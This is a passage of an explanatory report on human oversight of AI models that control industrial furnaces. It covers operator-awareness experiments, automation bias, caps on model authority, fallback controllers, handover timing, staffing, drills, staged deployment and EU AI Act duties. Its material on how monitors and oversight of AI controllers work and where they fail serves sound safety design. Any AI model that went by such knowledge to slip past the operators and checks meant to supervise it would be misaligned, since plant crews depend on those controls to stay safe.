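The abstract of the 2024 paper reports that awareness of the plant increased with the AI, but the results and discussion report a decrease, and the results are the better guide. Participants with the AI scored significantly lower on questions asked while they worked, although a questionnaire after each run showed no significant difference. Scores on the questions asked during work tended to rise with the number of alarms, and the AI group had fewer alarms, so part of the drop may reflect a calmer plant rather than a poorer understanding of it.

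Within the AI group, people who followed the advice more closely had *higher* awareness. Attentive people may simply be more likely to follow advice and stay aware, so this doesn't show that following advice raises awareness. Abbas and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and with dozens of variables and fewer than 50 people, some correlations would look strong by chance.

### Why the advice helped less in the alarm flood

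In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues separate the three faults and add two groups. They analysed 87 of the 92 participants across the four groups. The first group had a plain alarm list, the second had prioritised alarms, the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus the AI. The last two groups match those in the 2024 paper and are probably mostly the same people, so their results don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

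In the two tank faults, adding the AI sped up reactions and recovery and reduced the number of alarms, but it did not change the error rate in either fault. In the cooling fault with the alarm flood, the only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms; errors and consequences did not differ significantly.

During the alarm flood, people with prioritised alarms let the reactor overheat less often than people with a plain list (p = 0.034). This result is suggestive at best, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would be expected to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. It does fit the pattern in the pooled experiments, where automation that sorts information carries less risk than automation that chooses actions.

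The study found no effect from the AI, but with groups of 21 it could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement. If half the people without AI let the reactor overheat, the AI would have had to cut that to about one in eight for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The AI may plausibly have helped less here, though, because the best response to the cooling fault was a wave-like pattern that needed constant, abrupt changes to the cooling. Participants had to follow the changing advice while dealing with the alarms, and Abbas and colleagues observed that they found it hard to follow precisely. They suggest letting the program carry out such moves itself once the operator has confirmed. That would solve the problem of speed, but the operator would have to authorise a series of moves in the middle of an upset, when nobody has time to examine them.

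Evidence from nuclear power is more encouraging. In an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, which Abbas and colleagues summarise, 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. Choosing a procedure is a single decision that a person can then carry out step by step, so it suits an advisory system better than a task that requires constant adjustment to changing conditions.

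### Good advice and bad advice

The formaldehyde experiment treated the AI's suggestions as "ideally optimal" and counted any departure from them as human error. This is a sensible way to test whether good advice helps, but it can't show whether people would reject bad advice. A participant who carefully checked every suggestion would score no better than one who copied them all, and might score worse for being slower.

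Some of the results suggest that operators might miss bad advice from the AI. Eye tracking during the critical alarms showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. In the tank pressure fault, they also opened significantly fewer procedures. This saves time when the advice is right, but the procedure is one of the few things on the screen that could reveal a mistake.

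The two effects can be compared directly. Suppose a plant has 20 ordinary faults a year, and good advice raises the operator's success rate from 95% to 99%. That prevents 0.8 failures a year. If the operator misses 60% of the model's own dangerous errors, the plant loses the whole benefit once the model makes

0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.3

such errors a year. The real numbers are unknown, and the failures may differ in severity, but the sum explains how advice can help in every fault anyone has simulated and still make a plant less safe. The formaldehyde experiment measured something like the 95% and the 99%. It has nothing to offer on the 60%.

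Experiments outside process control do use wrong advice on purpose. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decisions in medical emergencies, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones, so the advice was 75% accurate. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared two displays in a task where people chose a target. In each set of eight suggestions, the AI picked the best target five times, a middling one twice and the worst once, which is also 75% accurate if the middling ones count as half right.

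A control-room experiment could likewise grade the AI's errors by severity. A plain count of accepted errors would treat accepting a slightly wasteful air setting, which does little harm, the same as accepting a dangerous cut in air, which operators most need to catch. The medical experiment placed its wrong recommendations in borderline cases to keep them believable. A furnace experiment that copied this design would leave out the confident, badly wrong recommendations that a leaking air inlet or a sudden change of fuel can produce.

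Neither design can reproduce the low error rate of a good furnace model. An operator who gets 20 recommendations a shift from a model that errs once in 1,000 recommendations would see a bad one about every 50 shifts. People who get wrong advice in a quarter of cases have good reason to stay suspicious, so a high detection rate in such an experiment would be a poor predictor of the detection rate in a plant.

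### Showing confidence and giving reasons

A displayed confidence figure could direct the operator's limited checking to where it is most useful. Suppose that 10 recommendations in 1,000 are bad. An operator with no confidence figures who checks 300 at random, and never misjudges one, catches 3 of them on average. Now let the screen mark 100 recommendations as doubtful, and suppose that 8 of the bad ones are among them. The operator checks 90 of the doubtful ones and only 45 of the other 900:

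bad ones caught = 0.90 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.3

That is more than twice as many errors caught, with fewer than half the checks. But if the fuel changes in a way the model doesn't detect, all ten bad recommendations may carry high confidence. The same operator would then catch 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 of them on average, a sixth of what random checking would have found. The display helps operators catch errors that the model assigns low confidence, but makes other errors harder to catch.

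Showing an exact number may itself affect how operators respond to a recommendation. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who felt that the exact value increased their trust also tended to react faster. This correlation is exploratory, and people who react quickly may just like exact numbers. A recommendation of 5.6 looks more certain than "4 to 7", but the extra digit shows only that a program calculated it. An owner who wants operators to think about a recommendation might still do better to show the range.

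Explanations have a similar problem, because trust is useful only if it falls when the advice is bad. Mancuso (2025), drawing on earlier studies, links clear reasoning with greater trust and poor explanations with less. Abbas and colleagues likewise found that people who rated the AI as easier to understand had higher awareness, but every explanation in their experiment accompanied good advice, so it couldn't show whether bad advice lowers trust. Trust ratings also aren't a reliable guide to behaviour. One participant ignored the AI, failed, and then gave it a higher trust score, perhaps because its advice looked better in hindsight.

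The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether one is given. "Stack oxygen is 5%, so reduce the air" is clear and persuasive, but it would be wrong in a heater with a bad air leak. An operator who knows about the leak can reject the advice at once because the explanation includes the reading behind it. The same explanation makes the bad advice more convincing to an operator who doesn't know about the leak. A proper test would therefore give both right and wrong advice, with equally fluent reasons, to operators who know the plant and to others who don't.

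### Students and long shifts

In the formaldehyde experiment, the fault began 60 seconds into the run. In a plant, a fault at a random moment in a 12-hour shift would come after six quiet hours on average, and most shifts have no faults. The runs also ended after 15 to 18 minutes, while complacency in the flight simulation took about 20 minutes to appear. So even if the AI had been wrong, the experiment would have tested people who were fresh, under observation and expecting trouble, which makes its results on noticing close to a best case.

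The students' results on diagnosis may be closer to a worst case, because their average familiarity with control rooms was 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. An experienced operator knows which analyser drifts and what a wet load looks like, and could reject advice that a student would have no grounds to question. Experienced operators also have less to gain from being told the procedure, so their speed might improve less.

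How experience affects people's reliance on a model is harder to predict. Abbas and colleagues compared six participants and found that those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures. Across the whole sample, though, participants who were more familiar with control rooms used the AI's suggestions more. Neither finding covers an operator who has worked with the same model for three years and seen it be right hundreds of times. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which includes the formaldehyde study in its review, makes recommendations for experiments on this kind of repeated use. For furnaces, these experiments would have to run for months.

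A plant might instead try to measure its operators' state directly. Amazu and colleagues looked for signs of a coming error in data that control systems can already record, such as which alarms people acknowledge and which displays they open. Abbas and colleagues used similar data to build a model that predicted with 95.8% accuracy which participants would fail in the alarm flood, often well in advance. They leave a further trial with new participants to later work. Body sensors are further from use. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, report that there is still no reliable way to assess mental workload across different workplaces.

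Logs of operators' actions have an advantage over sensors because operators don't have to wear anything. They work best during an upset, when struggling and capable operators press different buttons. On a quiet night, the logs may not show whether an operator is paying attention, because even an attentive operator may press nothing.

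## How oversight can be designed to work

Alertness is hard to judge, so a plant should depend on an operator's alertness as little as possible. Supporters of closed-loop control, advisory mode and independent protection disagree about who should make routine adjustments, but they could still agree on how far the model may move the controls, what takes over when it fails, and who may stop the furnace.

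In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that people who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so provide only an illusion of control. An operator who has only eight seconds to use a trip button is in that position.

### Limits on size, speed and range

Capping the size of the model's correction limits the harm from a single bad one. For example, engineers might let the model reduce the air supply to no more than 3% below the value the conventional control calculates. The cap should be set in the plant's own control system, as Kawasaki's adjustable range is, so that a fault in the model can't change it.

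A speed limit gives people time to notice a run of bad moves:

time to reach the cap = 3% / 0.25% per minute = 12 minutes

Increases in air can be faster, but they need a limit too, because a sudden rush of air can ignite a flooded furnace.

The third limit is a fixed range, such as a rule that the model may never cut the air when oxygen is below 2.2%. It is needed because the cap on size is measured from the conventional calculation, which may be wrong after a change of fuel.

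Some designs give the model even less authority. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) uses a learned model only to find good parameters for a simple conventional controller. In a simulated industrial process, this performed as well as the best learned controller while staying as reliable as the conventional one. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) similarly lets the model adjust only the parameters of an existing operating recipe, and reports acceptable control even early in training. Neither result comes from a furnace, but the principle is sound because engineers can read and check a parameter before it takes effect.

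Limits on the model reduce efficiency. On the US Department of Energy's example boiler, preventing the model from going below 2.5% oxygen, instead of 2%, gives up roughly $10,000 of fuel savings a year, which is a low price for a larger margin of air.

### Checking the inputs

A false oxygen reading can mislead both the model and the operator, so the plant needs a second reading from a different instrument. If the main analyser is in the stack and another is close to the fire, air leaks will normally make the stack reading higher. A program can learn the usual gap between the two readings and freeze the model's correction when the gap changes by more than, say, 1 percentage point.

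The threshold determines how many false alarms operators get. Suppose each analyser has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 0.28, and chance alone pushes it past 1 point about once in 2,500 checks. At one check a minute, that is a false alarm every day or two. If the program waits for two such readings in a row, purely random errors would cause a false alarm about once every ten years. Real errors often last several minutes, so the improvement would be smaller, but a short wait still prevents many false alarms with little loss of safety.

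A second copy of the model is a poor check because it can have the same faults as the first. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating safety-critical engineering, notes that in nuclear plants the main concern about digital controls is a software fault common to every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. For a furnace, that could mean checking the model with a heat-balance equation or having a person check it. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including the human senses.

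### Returning to conventional control

When a check fails, a backup controller has to take over at once. The standard arrangement in control engineering is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system nears the edge of its safe range. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to restrict the learned controller's authority without having to prove it safe. Most furnaces already have the simple controller, because the AI is added to conventional combustion control.

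The switch must happen while the plant is still within the simple controller's region of attraction, the set of conditions from which that controller can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this kind of design on path tracking for mobile robots, and it stayed safe when they injected faults. They also describe its main drawback, which is that the monitor has to switch early and often if engineers can prove recovery only from a small region. The plant then loses much of the model's benefit. The alternative is a filter that corrects each unsafe move, but filters can make the controls chatter back and forth.

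A flooded furnace lies outside the region, because the conventional temperature controller would add even more fuel. If the outlet temperature falls while fuel flow is rising, the automatic response should reduce the fuel and hold the dampers in place.

In other cases the transfer should not jolt the furnace. A typical controller calculates

output = K × error + I

where the error is the gap between setpoint and measurement, K is a fixed gain, and I is a running total that removes any lasting gap. While the model is in charge, the control system keeps resetting the total to

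I = current output − K × error

so that if the conventional controller took over at that instant, its output would equal the current one. Suppose the model has cut the air to 97 units and the conventional control wants 100. Without this tracking, the air would jump by 3 units. With it, the air starts at 97 and can return to 100 over three minutes.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a fallback on real gas-burning equipment. At a research factory in Darmstadt, a learned controller decided when to run a boiler and two combined heat and power units. If the water in a buffer tank left its permitted range (45–85°C during production), the original rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range, and then the learned controller resumed automatically. Automatic resumption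 is reasonable for a tank of warm water, but on a furnace it could keep operators from noticing that the model fails every hour, so a person should have to switch the model back on.

### Handing over before the hard part

If a model hands over control only when conditions are already bad, the operator has to take over when the task is hardest and there is the least time to act. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which concerns partly automated cars, proposes that automation should disengage when its estimated reliability falls below the human's. This rule is incomplete for a furnace, because the operator's chance of success also falls as time runs out. If the model's reliability has dropped to 60% and an operator with two minutes left would succeed 40% of the time, the rule keeps the model in control, although neither is reliable enough.

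It is safer to work backwards from the danger:

handover level = danger level + rate of fall × time the operator needs

Suppose carbon monoxide rises steeply once oxygen falls below 1%. The operator needs one minute to respond to the alarm, four to diagnose the fault and one to act, and the furnace needs another two to recover. If oxygen is falling by 0.1 points a minute, the AI must hand over control to the operator by the time oxygen reaches 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8%. If oxygen is falling by 0.5 points a minute, the handover would have to happen at 5%, but the furnace normally runs at 3%. The operator could not deal with that fault in time, so the response has to be automatic.

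The same sum shows how much time each kind of response leaves before oxygen reaches 1%:

| Response | Oxygen level that triggers it | Slow drift (0.1 points a minute) | Faster fall (0.5 points a minute) | Fan failure (5 points a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning to the operator | 2.2% | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Return to conventional control | 1.9% | 9 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 11 seconds |
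| Automatic shutdown | 1.2% | 2 minutes | 24 seconds | 2 seconds |

An early warning is useful when oxygen drifts down slowly, because the operator has time to find the cause and perhaps avoid a shutdown. *OperAItor* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents to handle faults in chemical plants, describes this as the operator's usual role, which is to choose a remedy after normal control has failed to cope and before protective equipment shuts the process down. When oxygen falls faster, only the automatic responses are quick enough. If a fan fails, even a shutdown triggered by low oxygen could come too late, because an analyser takes time to respond. The furnace therefore needs its separate trip on loss of combustion air.

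A useful handover message would also tell the operator the reason for the handover, the model's moves over the last ten minutes, and any instruments that disagree. If nobody acknowledges the message within a minute, the plant should automatically return to conventional control.

### Showing who controls what

An operator who is wrong about whether the model is controlling the air may rely on the wrong controller to handle a fault. One permanent panel can prevent this by showing whether each control is in manual, conventional or model mode, with every bypassed trip listed beside it.

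The panel should also show how much of its permitted correction the model is using, because a growing correction can be a sign of a drifting sensor even while the oxygen reading looks perfect. CISA and its partners add two requirements that an owner can write into the purchase contract. The operator must be able to disable the AI features, and the logs must record the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from the operator's.

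The evidence for such a panel is mostly indirect. The panel supplies information that operators have lacked in accidents, but no published trial appears to have measured whether it helps them take over control of a furnace faster.

### The authority to stop

At Martinez, operators kept troubleshooting because they had no set limit at which to stop. Engineers should therefore set shutdown limits before the model starts, and state for each one who acts, how they act, and when people move away from the equipment.

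A limit is of little use if the operator is afraid to act on it. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, a method Brabazon and Conlin (2001) developed for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes operators' willingness to start emergency recovery among the things a plant should assess. At ENEOS Materials, operators rang a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, which would have been a warning sign in such an assessment.

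Stopping early makes economic sense. If an unnecessary shutdown costs $200,000 and the accident would cost $350 million, as at Martinez, stopping saves money on average whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 1 in 1,750, even before counting injuries. Restarts are also risky, so the real threshold is somewhat higher. Managers can protect operators with a written rule that any of them may trip the furnace without permission. Reviewers should then consider what the operator could see at the time, not whether the shutdown proved necessary.

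### Staffing for the worst upset

Whether one operator is enough should be judged by the worst scenarios rather than by a quiet night. Brabazon and Conlin's method takes the scenarios that are worst in both consequences and workload, and applies sets of yes-or-no questions about detecting the fault, diagnosing it and recovering. The first question in one set is whether the operator ever leaves the control room. If the longest absence exceeds the shortest time in which a fault could become unrecoverable, the arrangement fails unless the plant has another reliable way to detect the fault.

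Suppose a lone operator can be away for 12 minutes, but a leaking fuel valve needs attention within 10. The plant may not need to hire anyone if it adds a pager with a tested backup, or an automatic trip. The method shows when there are too few people but doesn't calculate the right number. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) extends it to automated plants. In nuclear plants, where the stakes are higher, Britain's regulator, ONR, looks for enough qualified people to stay in control "under all foreseeable circumstances" (*Staffing Levels and Task Organisation*).

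Owners often reduce the crew once the model has proved reliable, as Mitsubishi's customer did after three months. Brabazon and Conlin recommend that owners assess the staffing change beforehand and again within six months. HSE warns that companies tend to analyse organisational changes less thoroughly than equipment changes, sometimes with fatal results.

### Manual running and drills

Scheduled manual running addresses the loss of skill. At Suginami, the AI reduced an operator's practice from roughly 550 corrections a year to 27. If each operator ran the furnace without the AI on one shift in ten, they would make about 55 corrections on those 20 shifts and 24 on the other 180. The total of 79 is about three times the current number. The plant would lose about a tenth of the AI's benefit. Nobody has shown that 79 corrections a year are enough, so the plant should measure how well operators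 perform on the manual shifts and adjust the schedule.

Drills should include errors by the model, because running the plant manually when nothing is wrong gives operators no practice in catching them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this kind of training with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system. An automatic aid detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two faults.

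When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed a second fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned the same lesson from one real failure, but on a furnace, a missed fault could cause an explosion.

The training did not carry over to a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked at all the readings needed to recognize the error. Drills must therefore include wrong advice as well as missing alarms, and teach people how to interpret the readings they check.

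*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training can't prevent people from following bad advice. The students' results are compatible with this, since the drilled group still missed nearly one fault in five. Each group also had only about ten people, and the test was on the same day as the training. Drills are worth having, but a plant should rely on its operators only as far as the drill results justify.

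### Widening the model's authority in stages

The model should first run without controlling the furnace, so that engineers can compare its proposals with what operators did. It should then advise operators, then control the furnace within narrow limits, and finally within wider ones. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, an itotinsider article sponsored by an AI supplier, reports that advanced process control took almost 30 years to go through similar stages. At the Fadhili gas plant, Yokogawa introduced its controllers in three phases and used the plant's existing safety functions, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025).

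The Darmstadt trial shows why a simulator can't replace the later stages. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In three-day tests on the real equipment, operating costs were 8.6 cents with the controller and 8.3 with the old rules, and the water fell short of its target temperature by 3.5°C with the controller and 1.1°C with the old rules. The tests were short and began from different conditions, so the small difference in cost may mean little. But the large saving did not appear on the real equipment, even though the engineers had calibrated the simulator with data from the plant.

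Each stage needs a test that the model can fail. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose one that starts with a written contract specifying the conditions the controller must handle, the highest acceptable chance of failure and the fallback controller. The test approves the controller, rejects it, or abstains and leaves the fallback in control. In simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method and 16.4% when the test had no option to abstain.

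Even if only 4.4% of approvals are unsafe, that is about one approved controller in 23, so a furnace whose controller passed such a test would still need its safety trips. The share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4% when conditions differed from the contract by 30%, or to 9.2% if the engineers kept recalibrating the test. Approvals can therefore go out of date, and the model should return to an earlier stage when the plant changes fuel, fits a different burner or moves an analyser.

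Retraining is more contentious, because suppliers want to update models often. In principle, if the limits and fallback keep the furnace safe whatever the model does, engineers can replace the model without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that nobody had stated precisely when this holds, and that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions. Until that is settled, a retrained model should again start without control of the furnace. This needn't disrupt operations much, because the old version can keep running the furnace while engineers test the new one.

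### Measuring oversight

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI-built software, suggests measures of human oversight that are more informative than a count of interventions. One is the share of deliberately inserted faults that people catch. Another compares how often people override the machine with how often it is wrong, because a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not checking its work.

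Operators' confidence is a poor measure of how well they catch an AI's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise an AI programming agent that sometimes made mistakes. People readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed. When nothing signalled the mistake, they often missed it and remained highly confident, even though many had run generic checks. Drills should therefore include some faults that set off no alarm.

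A crew must catch 29 out of 29 injected faults to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, because a crew that catches exactly 90% on average would get all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If it misses one, it needs 45 out of 46. Running this many tests in a simulator is feasible over a few months, although crews that know they are in a drill will probably do better than on an ordinary shift.

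The plant should record how long it takes to reach a safe state after the first abnormal reading, as well as whether the fault was caught. The slowest 5% of cases matter more than the average. Jang and colleagues report another measure, the share of runs in which the fallback has to take over, which was 11.4% in their simulations. If that share rises on a furnace, the model may be going out of date. Engineers should review the share every week, because a slow trend is hard to see from the control room.

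### A specification for one gas-fired heater

This example uses a 10 MW natural-gas heater with a fan, cross-limiting and a flame detector on every burner. Conventional control holds oxygen at 3%, or about 15% excess air. Two analysers of different makes measure oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane just above the flames. One serves the combustion control and the model, and the other serves the safety instrumented system. The model may correct only the air flow, and has no access to the fuel or the burner management system. The numbers below are illustrative, and an owner would have to replace them with results from a hazard study of the actual heater.

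| Condition | Required response | Who acts, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 2.2% for 30 seconds | warning; the model may not cut air further | operator acknowledges within 1 minute and finds the cause within 5 |
| Oxygen below 1.9%, analysers 1 point apart for 2 minutes, or a warning not acknowledged | return to conventional control; model stays off until an engineer releases it | automatic; transfer takes up to 3 minutes |
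| Outlet temperature falling for 1 minute while fuel flow rises | cut fuel by 10% and hold the dampers | automatic; operator then reduces fuel further or trips the heater |
| Oxygen below 1.2% for 5 seconds, or carbon monoxide above 2,000 ppm | shut off all fuel | safety instrumented system, immediately |
| Any tube at its design temperature | trip from the control room; nobody approaches the heater | operator, within 1 minute and without further diagnosis |
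| Any alarm still unexplained after 10 minutes | trip from the control room | operator, without asking permission |

The model's authority would widen as follows:

| Stage | Permitted correction to air | Shortest duration | Results required before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running without control | none | 8 weeks | no proposal that would have taken oxygen below 2.2% |
| Advice | operator approves each change | 8 weeks | operators reject 29 out of 29 injected bad recommendations, or 45 out of 46 |
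| Limited closed loop | −1.5% to +3% | 6 months | fallback works in 59 out of 59 tests; 95% of drills reach a safe state within 8 minutes; at most one false warning a week |
| Wider authority | −3% to +6% | review every year | operators and fallback pass the same tests every six months |

In both closed-loop stages, the model may cut air by at most 0.25% a minute. A full 3% cut would leave 1.15 × 0.97 = 1.116 times the air needed, or about 2.4% oxygen, just above the warning level. Passing all 59 fallback tests shows with 95% confidence that the fallback works at least 95% of the time. That reliability is good enough for a layer backed by an independent trip, but not for the trip itself.

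One board operator must always be in the control room, with a second person available to take over any other furnace during an upset. Each operator works one shift a month without the model and does four simulator drills a year. The model goes back to the first stage after retraining, a burner change or a move to gas that contains hydrogen.

A supporter of closed-loop control could fairly object that this is a lot of oversight for a 3% adjustment. The heater burns about $1.4 million of gas a year, assuming it runs for 8,000 hours and gas costs $5 per million Btu. Lowering oxygen from 3% to 2.4% would save roughly 0.3% of that, or $4,000 a year, which wouldn't cover the drills, let alone the second analyser. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and for a well-tuned gas heater it probably would. The case for a model is stronger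 at a waste incinerator, where it can replace dozens of manual corrections a day. But an incinerator's fuel keeps burning after a trip, so the fallback controller and the crew would have to do more.

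## What the law requires of human oversight in plants

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of any AI system that it classes as high-risk. Some furnace models will fall into that class, though many optimisers probably won't. The oversight requirement for high-risk systems takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

### When a combustion model is high-risk

A model can be high-risk because of what the plant supplies. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A model can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this applies when the model is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU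 product laws and needs a conformity assessment by an independent body.

Both routes depend on the definition of "safety component", which the EU changed in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

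A model that cuts off the fuel when it detects a lost flame is clearly a safety component. An efficiency optimiser is harder to classify, because its supplier can truthfully write "saves fuel" in the manual even though a fault might leave the fire short of air. In a furnace with 15% excess air, a fault could cause a shortage if the model is allowed to cut the air by 20%, but not if the plant's own control system limits the cut to 3%. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one plant and not in another, and an owner who limits it tightly gets a safer furnace and possibly fewer legal duties.

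The new wording doesn't settle whether to count the plant's other protection when judging if a fault in the model would "endanger" anyone. If a working burner management system counts, hardly any optimiser is a safety component, but if it doesn't, a great many closed-loop optimisers are. Either reading is defensible. The omnibus's preamble leans towards leaving optimisers out, but the operative text is broader, and a cautious owner would assume that a model is high-risk if it could starve the fire within its permitted range.

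The Commission published draft guidelines to help with such questions on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the new definition was signed into law. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as limiting safety components in critical infrastructure to AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes functions that only inform or optimise. Another law firm's note, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the result "a narrow gateway". However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

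An AI system that is a safety component probably stays in the high-risk class even if it only advises and an operator approves its recommendations. The Act exempts some listed uses that only prepare for a human decision, but Cuatrecasas reports that under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation doesn't count as preparatory. A recommendation to close a damper by 4% is specific in this sense.

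### A district-heating boiler, an incinerator and a steel furnace

| Plant | What brings it under the Act | Efficiency optimiser | Model that performs a safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| District-heating boiler | supplies heating; often also pressure equipment | not high-risk unless its failure would endanger people | high-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Waste incinerator | sells heat or electricity; its boiler is pressure equipment | the same, but a dangerous failure is easier to imagine | the same date if it supplies heat or power; otherwise probably 2 August 2028 |
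| Steel reheating furnace | machinery, since it moves steel through the fire | the same | probably high-risk, with requirements due in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

The district-heating boiler is the simplest case, provided it counts as critical infrastructure, which a small boiler serving a few buildings might not. Burning waste is not on the Act's list, so two identical incinerator furnaces with identical models could be subject to different duties because only one plant sells electricity, although the danger to the crew is the same.

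A steel furnace supplies heat to nobody but its owner, so only product law can bring it under the oversight requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A model that retrains itself in service fits that description. It is open to dispute whether a model that engineers train once and then freeze also fits.

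The omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says that a manufacturer will in principle need one conformity assessment where it might have needed two. That is a sensible saving, but the omnibus's list of what the new machinery rules must reflect leaves out Article 26, which sets the duties of the company that uses the system. The list does include the design requirements, quality management, record-keeping and incident reporting, which are all duties of the manufacturer. Boilers that count as pressure equipment didn't move, so Article 26 will still apply when a company uses a high-risk model on one of them.

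### Dates and existing models

In December 2026, no furnace owner has to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. The AI Act duty that already applies to ordinary optimisers is a mild "AI literacy" duty, which requires suppliers and users to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. They used to have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the omnibus weakened the duty so that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

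The delay came partly from missing technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially referenced, is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on suppliers' quality management, and the rest were still in development. Owners therefore have no harmonised standard defining adequate oversight of a furnace.

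The duties won't apply to many models for much longer, because the rules cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. A supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model afterwards. Uniper's neural network at a German waste plant would be exempt on this basis, even if it turned out to be a safety component. The omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. This matters a great deal for furnace models because some suppliers retrain them routinely.

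### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act in full. The omnibus did not change the two articles on oversight.

Article 14 applies to the design of a high-risk system. Its supplier must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, with measures that match the risk and the system's autonomy. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

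- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it does
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The stop button stops the AI system, not necessarily the furnace. Pressing it would normally return the fire to conventional control, which is usually safe, but not in a flooded heater. An incinerator with waste burning on the grate cannot be brought to a safe state quickly. A supplier who takes "safe state" seriously would have to specify what happens in such cases, and a button that only switches off the model wouldn't be enough.

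Article 26 requires the plant to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The plant must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. As an employer, it must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. The plant must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is long enough to investigate an explosion but may be too short to investigate a boiler tube that bursts after running slightly too hot for a year.

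The most useful requirement in Article 26 is that human overseers have the necessary authority. At ENEOS Materials in Japan, where EU law does not apply, operators called a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI. A European plant that required such a call for a high-risk system would have trouble arguing that its overseer had that authority.

### South Korea's law and the cyber agencies' advice

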